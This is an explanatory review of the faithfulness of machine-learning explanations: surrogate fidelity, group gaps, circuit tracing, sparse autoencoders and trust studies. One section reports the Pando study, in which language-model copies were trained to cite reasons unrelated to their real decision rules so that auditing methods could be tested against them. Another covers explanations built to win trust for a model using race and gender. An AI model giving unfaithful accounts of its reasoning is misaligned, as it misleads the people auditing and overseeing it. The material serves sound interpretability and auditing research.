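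The shortfall from 0.78 to 0.67 is suspiciously large. If the models had all been fitted and tested on the same population, it would mean that about 85% of the network's squared error was a linear function of the features, and a simple linear correction would have raised the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the way the models were trained or the data were split. The main lesson holds either way, because no linear surrogate could have beaten the best linear model, so none could have reproduced any of the network's advantage over that model.

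### Gaps between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how fidelity differs between demographic groups. They used four datasets, on income, passing the bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression and explained both with LIME, SHAP, an additive model and a small decision tree. With LIME, fidelity for the worst-served group was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below the average. With the two global surrogates, the additive model and the tree, it was between 0 and 13.5 points below. Yet LIME's overall fidelity was above 85% in every case.

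The largest gaps in fidelity were between racial groups, in explanations of the neural network's predictions about the bar exam. That dataset has five racial groups, some probably small, so chance accounts for some of the worst group's shortfall. The income data have only two groups, men and women, and LIME's fidelity to the neural network differed by 20.6 points between them. The group with the lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average, which implies that it was the larger group. A lender therefore can't assume that minorities always get the worst explanations.

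SHAP showed no gaps when it used all the features, because its values add up to the prediction by construction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some of the features, as people often do to shorten explanations. Shorter LIME explanations also had larger gaps.

Different measures of fidelity can give opposite results. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more equally, the surrogate tree's average fidelity gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points on one measure but rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points when measured by AUC.

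A surrogate can have equal fidelity in two groups and still misrepresent discrimination between them. Suppose an ensemble refuses 30% of one group and 10% of another. In the first group, the surrogate approves a third of the applicants the ensemble refuses and otherwise agrees with it. In the second, it wrongly approves 5% of all applicants and wrongly refuses another 5%. Its fidelity is 90% in both groups, but its refusal rates are 20% and 10%, so it halves the apparent difference. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that, in general, a surrogate changes the difference in approval rates by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, with errors in opposite directions cancelling out. An auditor therefore needs to know the direction of the errors as well as their number.

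*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tested six explanation methods on three datasets and found that these gaps were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated data to separate the causes. LIME's gaps grew when the training data left out part of the disadvantaged group's range, when the link between a feature and the outcome differed between groups, and when the model lacked a relevant feature. These effects were larger for neural networks than for linear models. The second and third causes also widened the gaps in real income data. A lender may therefore need to fix its data or its model, not just its explanation method.

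Changing only the explanation method has had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues refitted LIME with extra weight on the cases it first got wrong, which reduced the fidelity gaps between groups for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the surrogate tree's training data did not help much on most datasets. Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who relies on explanations, and estimated that unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. That number is only illustrative, because they took the officer's behaviour from studies of a different task.

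A surrogate that works equally well for men and women and for each racial group may still work badly for a combination, such as Black women. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), only a few systematic methods test for this. The main obstacle is sample size. If a combination makes up 2% of applicants, a test sample of 300 contains about six of them. *MESD* (2026), which measures differences in the stability of explanations across such combinations, uses a statistical adjustment for small groups. A lender can often do better by testing the surrogate on every past applicant from a small group, because measuring fidelity does not require knowing who repaid.

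### Disagreement and instability

Fidelity as defined above applies only to explanations that make predictions. Many explanations only list important features, and people often judge those by whether different methods agree.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use post-hoc explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. They mostly ignored differences in the numbers, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values have different meanings.

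Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. Disagreement tended to be worse for more complex models and for data with more features. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well about which regions mattered (rank correlation 0.90), while two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In 86% of the answers to a separate online study, practitioners either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

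These results do not show how often any method is wrong, because the methods do not all measure the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, way of altering inputs and definition of a feature's value. It recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output and group the features in the same way. Agreement also proves little, because two methods that rely on unrealistic artificial applicants may make the same mistake.

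Testing a method on a model whose workings are known reveals more. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied LIME and KernelSHAP to their explainable boosting machine for heart attacks, whose feature importances they could calculate exactly. KernelSHAP put about 86% of pairs of features in the right order with 25 samples and about 94% with 500, so its errors came largely from too little computation. LIME levelled off at about 81% however many samples it used, and only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten. Part of the difference may arise because LIME's coefficients do not measure quite the same thing as the model's importances, but a user who read them as importances would be misled.

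Even a surrogate with high fidelity may not be the only good explanation. Seppäläinen and colleagues point out that many different local surrogates often fit the same case about equally well. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds a similar problem for whole models, which can make the same predictions but receive different SHAP values if they belong to different classes, such as trees and linear models. A lender that calculates SHAP values from its surrogate because the surrogate runs faster may therefore get the wrong values for the ensemble, even when fidelity is high.

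### Error bounds and abstention

Some recent methods attach an error bound to each explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes each applicant by yes-or-no conditions and gives weights to at most k of them, which must add up exactly to the model's output for that applicant. In the paper's example, a model sets an interest rate of 8%, and the explanation attributes −3 points to a low ratio of debt to income and +11 points to a short credit history. LIME does not require the weights to add up in this way, and in the paper's experiments it consistently failed to reproduce the model's output even for the case it was explaining.

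Among similar applicants for whom the weighted conditions give the same total, some may get a different decision. Koriche and colleagues call their share the relevance error and prove that it is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the surrogate's approximation error in the neighbourhood, where k is the number of conditions in the explanation and σ controls how close the neighbours are. With σ = 3, each neighbour differs from the applicant on about 5% of the conditions. For an explanation with five conditions, the multiplier is about 1.3, so an approximation error of 2% guarantees a relevance error below 2.6%. With σ = 0, the neighbours are completely random and the multiplier is 32, so the bound is useless unless the approximation error is tiny.

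The guarantee applies to artificial neighbours whose conditions change independently, so one might lose a job but keep the salary. The lender would still need to check the explanation on real applicants before telling anyone that 97% of similar people get the same decision.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) starts with an explanation from any method and looks for the largest box around the applicant in which it stays accurate enough. The algorithm queries the model at many points in a box. If the explanation is accurate enough at all of them, the algorithm tries a bigger box, and otherwise a smaller one. The lender could then tell a loan officer that an explanation holds for incomes within, say, $3,000 of the applicant's.

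The algorithm can miss a small pocket where the explanation fails. With 1,000 random queries, the chance of missing the pocket is less than 1% if it fills 0.5% of the box, but about 61% if it fills 0.05%. Dhurandhar and colleagues reduce this risk by searching more heavily around the points where the explanation fits worst, but no finite number of queries can rule out every pocket without further assumptions about the model.

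Another approach is to give no explanation when a good one is unavailable. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's confidence in its predictions is a poor guide to which explanations a lender, for example, should withhold. On sleep data, ranking cases by confidence separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUC of 0.24, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the bad explanations tended to accompany the confident predictions.

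REX is a separate classifier trained to recognise bad explanations. It reached AUCs of 0.67 to 0.99 on five datasets where quality was defined as a combination of faithfulness, stability and plausibility. This test favoured REX, because its inputs included measurements of faithfulness and stability. A harder test used 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot in soccer will score, each rated by five people. REX's AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.46 for the model's confidence.

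Those ratings measured whether people agreed with an explanation, not whether it was true of the model. If an ensemble relies on a silly feature, an accurate explanation will look wrong to a loan officer. A system that withholds implausible explanations would then hide the fault that most needs attention. A lender should therefore decide when to withhold an explanation by measuring how much it disagrees with the model, and send implausible explanations to the model's developers.

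*Selective Explanations* (2024) offers a less drastic option for feature attributions. Its method predicts which inputs a fast approximation will explain poorly and uses more computation on those. This reduces approximation error, but it doesn't help when even the exact attribution would be misleading.

Abstention also changes the meaning of the reported error. If a surrogate explains only the 90% of decisions it reproduces, none of its explanations comes with a wrong prediction, but a tenth of applicants get no explanation. If most of those applicants belong to one group, the gap between groups remains, with missing explanations in place of wrong ones.

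### What a fidelity report should contain

Some published research still omits measurements of how well a surrogate fits the model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) compares several explanation methods, some of which use a surrogate's slopes instead of the model's. The paper acknowledges that it did not separately measure the surrogate's fidelity on held-out data, so readers cannot tell whether those methods' scores reflect the slopes or a badly fitting surrogate.

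A useful report would let readers judge whether the surrogate is good enough for their purpose. The table shows, with invented figures, what a lender might include.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Models compared | Approve-or-refuse decisions of the July ensemble; surrogate tree with 10 leaves |
| Test inputs | 6,000 random applications from August to October, none used to fit or choose the surrogate |
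| Overall disagreement | 120 of 6,000, or 2.0% (95% interval: 1.7% to 2.4%) |
| Disagreement by decision | 60 of 300 refusals, or 20% (16% to 25%); 60 of 5,700 approvals, or 1.1% (0.8% to 1.4%) |
| Disagreement by group | Rate, interval and direction of errors for each group, and a list of groups too small to assess |
| Accuracy | Error rates of the ensemble, the best simple model and the surrogate on the same loans, and which model was right when they disagreed |
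| Stability | How much the surrogate's rules changed when refitted on new samples |
| Abstention | When the lender withholds an explanation, and how often this happens in each group |
| Next test | Every three months, and after any change to the ensemble or the mix of applicants |

For a local surrogate, the report should also state the region it covers and how the lender generated any artificial inputs. For feature attributions, it should give the baseline and the number of samples.

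This surrogate has a fidelity of 98% but misses a fifth of the ensemble's refusals. It might be good enough to give staff a rough picture of whom the ensemble approves, but the lender should not use it to predict who will be refused. Before quoting the surrogate's rules in a refusal letter, the lender should at least check that the surrogate also refuses that applicant.

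## Controlled tests: explanations of neural networks checked against known answers

Fidelity scores do not measure faithfulness, so researchers who want to test faithfulness directly need to know beforehand how a model makes its predictions. They can train a network on a rule they chose, or on data to which they added a fault, then apply an explanation method and score how much of the rule or fault it recovers.

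A lender could run such a test by training a copy of its model on invented outcomes that depend only on income and missed payments. Any explanation that attributed a decision to an applicant's age would then be wrong, even if it predicted the copy's decisions well. The lender would have to make age vary independently of missed payments in the invented data, because otherwise the copy might learn to use age as a substitute.

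### Planted decision rules

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, to follow known rules. Each copy answered one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a policy. Every case had ten named fields, five with two possible values and five numeric. For each copy, the researchers drew a random decision tree as the rule, using one to four of the fields, and trained the copy on 100,000 examples. They kept only copies that matched their tree on more than 95% of held-out cases.

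An auditor can simply ask a language model for its reasons, so a method that examines the network's internals is useful only if it reveals more than asking does. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied what the copies had learned to say about themselves:

- With no stated reasons, a copy learned from answers alone.
- With faithful reasons, it learned to follow each answer with the conditions that had really produced it.
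- With unfaithful reasons, it learned to give the right answer but to cite conditions from a different tree, which shared no fields with the real one.

Another language model, GPT-5.1, acted as the auditor. It received ten cases with the copy's answers, plus the output of at most one explanation method for those cases, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the copy's answers to 90 other cases.

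The researchers elicited stated reasons by starting the copy's reply with its answer and the word "because" and letting it continue. The gradient method measures how much a small change to each word of the input would shift the copy's preference between yes and no, and relevance patching refines that calculation. The logit lens converts the network's state at each layer into the words the network would predict from that state. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing split the network's internal state into more readable parts. For comparison, a tree search generated decision trees that fitted the ten answers and took their majority vote, without examining the network.

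| Information used besides the ten answers | No stated reasons | Faithful reasons | Unfaithful reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
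| Tree search | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, but the differences between methods are more precise because every method was tested on the same copies and cases. Asking the copies worked best when they gave true reasons and was slightly harmful when they gave false ones. Relevance patching helped in all three conditions. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing never beat the ten answers alone by more than half a point.

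The tree search did nearly as well as relevance patching on the copies with unfaithful reasons, although it used only the ten answers and the assumption that the rule was a tree. Knowing that a model is simple can therefore help about as much as looking inside it, which fits the theoretical results of Günther and colleagues.

Predicting answers is a demanding test of an explanation because a full tree with four levels has 16 leaves, and ten cases cannot reach them all. On these trees, relevance patching raised the auditor's accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, but it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 34.0% to 56.7%. The F1 score is more relevant to a lender writing a refusal letter, who already knows the model's decision and needs to name the right factors.

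Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the methods failed. Whether a field was part of the planted rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in importance scores from relevance patching and 19% in those from gradients, but at most 2.3% in those from the other methods they analysed. The logit lens's scores depended mainly on which field was being scored, whether or not the copy used it. A network can represent an applicant's age clearly without basing any decision on it, and an explanation method that detects only the representation will mislead the reader.

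An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. The best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

### What internal access can add to questioning

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any internal method can improve predictions. Let Y be the model's answer to a new case X, D the cases it has already answered, V its stated reasons and W the output of the internal method. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information, then

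0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The quantity I is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has D, V and X.

The gain cannot be negative because a predictor can always ignore W. For the upper limit, let p be the probability of "yes" given what the auditor already knows. The best guess is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. Learning W changes p, and average accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, from information theory, bounds this average using the mutual information between W and the answer. The gain is at most 10 percentage points if W carries 0.02 nats of information about the answer, and zero if W carries none.

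An auditor who can submit any case to the model can learn its answer to X by asking, so internal access doesn't help predict that answer. Internal access is more useful when the auditor can submit only a few cases. With only three answered cases, relevance patching did about 10 points better than the answers alone on the copies without faithful reasons, and this advantage shrank as the number of cases grew.

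The theorem is about predicting answers, not finding the reasons for them. An auditor who wants to know which of two correlated features a lender's model uses may need to look inside the model even after seeing all its decisions on real applicants. The bound is also only an upper limit, since an auditor may fail to use the information in W.

### Saliency maps and unknown faults

Earlier tests on images showed that a convincing explanation can have little to do with the model. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. A map that stays the same under these changes cannot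 describe what the network learned.

Maps made from plain gradients changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using a trained network. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the pixels' scores no longer matched the originals.

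Later researchers found that these checks rank methods poorly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise score very well on the original checks, because they change completely each time. A faithful map should stay partly the same, because randomising a network's upper layers cannot make it respond to something its lower layers ignore, such as the grass in a photograph. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients did.

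The images with two objects make a better test than randomising a network because each image has a right answer. When a network is randomised, we know only that its explanation should change, not how.

Unlike researchers who plant a fault, someone checking a real model usually does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to photographs of dogs and to X-rays. In the training data, the added signal appeared with only one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. The faulty networks they studied relied so heavily on the signal that adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

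When a test image contained the tag, the saliency maps highlighted it, even for networks that ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the researchers compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Plain gradient maps had an average similarity to the ideal of 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. When the images did not contain the tag, the maps showed no clear sign of the fault. None of the saliency methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

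TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the tester supplies, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but only if the tester thought to check for them, and it struggled with the blur even when the tester checked for it. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend networks that classify dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty network was 4. Explanations lowered it to 3 among people who had not been warned about possible faults. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

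*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting signals the tester does not know about. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on such signals.

Choosing which cases to test matters as much as choosing the method. LIME could reveal that Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier relied on message headers because the posts being explained contained those headers. If a lender's model reacts to a code that only one branch uses, explanations of applications from other branches may never reveal that reliance.

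### Replacement models and error terms

No small model comes close to reproducing what a large language model does. Some developers therefore build language models to be interpretable from the start, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. For ordinary language models, researchers try to rewrite parts of the network's computation in a more readable form.

Individual neurons are hard to read because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that the network has more concepts than neurons and represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It approximates the network's internal state x at one layer as

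x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a learned direction and each z measures how active it is. The training process penalises both approximation errors and activity, so only a few of the z values are above zero for any one word. Researchers usually call each direction a feature, though it is not an input like the features of a loan application. They name it after the kinds of text that activate it.

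*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a replacement model built with a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder. A language model's layers contain attention, which moves information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the MLP output in its own layer and every later layer. The replacement model uses these predictions in place of the MLPs and leaves attention unchanged.

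For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. Its replacement model made the same top prediction for the next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier text would probably be higher. The transcoder reconstructed the MLP outputs with an average error of about 11.5%, and even modest errors in each layer can add up and change the predicted token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

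Some vision models may be easier to replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports that transcoders can stand in for MLPs, especially in later layers, without lowering accuracy on images the models were not specifically trained to classify. Accuracy sometimes improved, which means that some predictions changed, so accuracy does not measure how closely the replacement matches the original.

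A 50% match is too low to explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model then reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, and they can draw a graph of how its features and error terms influence one another.

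For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the total, which combined to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, so the last digit had changed but the estimate of size was still intact. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91. This does not fit the idea that the model doubles the remaining digit, which would explain the 8 in 98 (9 + 9 = 18) but predicts 92 in the second test (6 + 6 = 12).

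### What a recorded error term is worth

Adding the error terms guarantees an exact match, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The error terms also show how much the features left out, and at which layer and word. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's words through readable features, and 39% came from error terms. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly explained steps, was 80%. Researchers can use these scores to set aside the graphs with the largest gaps.

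The size of an error term does not show what it contains. Suppose a lender's language model summarises an application and mentions fraud. A graph might trace 70% of the influence on that word to a mismatch between two addresses and the other 30% to error terms. Those terms could contain either many harmless details or the applicant's nationality.

The error terms also do not capture everything that is missing. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, a graph cannot show why the model drew on one word of the prompt and not another. Readers also rarely see the full graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The standard pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by about 20%.

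Even a graph with no error can show the wrong steps. The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small hand-built network whose output is true when exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. One layer makes the two comparisons, and the next layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but it used a lookup table that went straight from the inputs to the final answer. Cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, so the step that the transcoder skipped is essential.

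The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. An active feature can contribute to later layers with almost no increase in the penalty, whereas activating another feature in a later layer adds to it. A transcoder that works on one layer at a time cannot skip steps like this, but on Ameisen and colleagues' example prompt, it traced only 37% of the influence back to the prompt, compared with 61% for the cross-layer version. A researcher who chose the tool with the smaller error terms might therefore get a less faithful account. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, an outside replication, supports the claim that the method can find interesting structure, but hints that different sparse models may break down the same mechanism differently.

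Because their replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues test its graphs by changing features in the original model. The graphs' influence scores between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A long chain of steps in a graph therefore deserves less trust than a short one, unless someone has tested each step.

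The features themselves may also be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial network states by mixing 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others rare, as in real networks. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in these states, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common, so these tools would probably miss a rare but dangerous behaviour.

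Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These versions scored almost as well as normal ones on how easily their features could be described (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). However, the mildest restriction left plenty of room to learn, because it allowed a random direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated target.

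In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to the language model itself. In many settings, autoencoders got similar interpretability scores whether the language model was trained or had random weights. A feature with a clear description is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept, and even weaker evidence that the model uses it.

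### Simplified models on new data

One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found that simplified networks make such mistakes. They trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets, where the model has to close each bracket with the matching type. They then simplified the part of the network that selects which earlier bracket to look at by keeping only the strongest few dimensions of its internal representation.

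With just four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original still performed almost perfectly but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated the original. A different simplification forced the network to use only one earlier bracket at a time. It matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, so anyone who studied it would have overestimated the original on deeper nesting.

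Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such names to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap, so not every change in the data reduces agreement.

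A likely reason is that the strongest dimensions are not always the ones that matter on harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example of a network that had learned both an easy feature and a hard one. The network identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept two dimensions, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four.

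A developer who uses a simplified model to predict a system's behavior in an emergency should therefore test the simplified model on inputs that differ from the training data in several ways. An error term helps on a new prompt only if someone recalculates it for that prompt, which requires running the original model.

### From planted rules to learned behaviour

Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle with short rules on labelled fields are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That is plausible, but their test may have been unusually hard for some tools. The sparse autoencoders and transcoders came from Gemma Scope, a ready-made collection for the original Gemma models, so they may have lacked features for the planted rules. Tools trained on the modified model might do better. The training that planted the rules also adjusted only parts of the attention layers, whereas ordinary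 training alters the whole network. Circuit tracing treats attention patterns as fixed, so it may have missed some of the change.

The success of gradients may not carry over either. Every relevant fact in *Pando* had its own field, so the researchers could add up the scores of the words in that field. In a long letter to a lender, the decisive fact might be spread over several sentences or only implied. Asking for reasons worked well with copies that had been trained to give true ones, but most language models have had no such training.

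Planted faults are often stronger than natural ones. A network that changes its prediction 85% of the time when a tag is present is easier to detect than one that gives the tag a little weight in borderline cases. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial directions were random and active independently, whereas real concepts often occur together, so the 7–9% recovery rate is not an estimate for real language models. Counterexamples generalize better than scores. The hand-built network shows that perfect reconstruction does not guarantee a faithful explanation, but not how often the problem occurs.

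A lender can get more relevant scores by planting faults in some copies of its own model, leaving others clean, and giving them all to testers who do not know which are which. Suppose the testers report a fault in 60% of the faulty copies and 20% of the clean ones. They report no fault in 40% of the faulty copies and 80% of the clean ones, so a report of no fault in the real model only halves the odds that it has a fault of that kind.

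## Experiments with people: what readers do with approximate explanations

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people can do something with it. Some researchers ask participants whether they trust a model, others test whether participants can predict its outputs, and others score the decisions participants make with its advice. Good results on one measure do not guarantee good results on another. A loan officer could trust an ensemble more after reading its explanations, but still be unable to predict which applicants it will refuse and approve just as many bad loans. Researchers rarely measure all of these at once. A review of medical research, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, their decisions to accept advice and their performance together.

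### Trust in a classifier that used race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a close imitation of an objectionable model could win people's trust. They studied bail decisions, in which a US judge should release a defendant until trial only if the defendant is unlikely to flee or commit another crime. Their data covered 37 features of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts had released.

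Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students, all with at least some knowledge of bail decisions, which features a model should use. Most students wanted to exclude race and gender, and the features they most wanted to include were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. It classified 83% of defendants in the test data correctly. The classifier was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could find out what people thought of it when they knew how it worked.

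In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three surrogates. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of those four features | 97.3% | 70% |
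| Surrogate with the two wanted features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the last surrogate were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw its real rules. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the ratio is imprecise because only about ten students saw each version. Only one of the 11 students who saw the real rules trusted the classifier (9.1%), and if one more had, the ratio would have been about five. The researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In their written reasons, the students mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

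The surrogate that the students trusted most made the same decision as the classifier for 98.2% of defendants. Removing race and gender from the rules therefore changed the students' opinions far more than it changed the decisions. The students might have learned more from comparing the classifier's decisions for different racial groups than from any of the lists of rules.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. They call an explanation misleading if it leads people to trust a model they would reject if they knew how it worked, or to reject one they would trust. Suppose x₁ is a feature people want a model to use, x₂ is one they want to prohibit, and the two are equal for every person. The model predicts "risky" when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation predicts "risky" when x₁ is at least zero. Their predictions match for everyone,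 so the approximation error is zero, yet the explanation omits the only feature the model uses.

No sample of real people, however large, can reveal this difference, so someone has to read the model or run it on invented cases in which x₁ and x₂ differ. A second theorem extends the result to imperfect correlations, provided the permitted features contain enough information to reproduce most of the model's decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite other studies showing that people can deceive explanation methods.

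The six students who were not in the main experiment could question the classifier interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to query a model directly.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

People's reported trust in a model is a poor guide to how they use it. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people using a highly accurate classifier followed its recommendations more often when its explanations had high fidelity than when they were random, but reported similar trust in both cases. With a less accurate classifier, low-fidelity explanations reduced trust, but high-fidelity ones did not raise it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who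 reported relying more on an AI system tended to agree with it less. The correlation was −0.35 in two of the three groups, and weaker and not significant in the third.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured trust, reliance and accuracy in the same people. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations that compared parts of each image with images from the training data. The predictions reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations made them slightly more confident but had no significant effect on their trust, reliance on the model or average error, which was 14.3 days. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it.

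With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Clinicians also reacted in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. With explanations, one clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

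### Predicting the model from imperfect explanations

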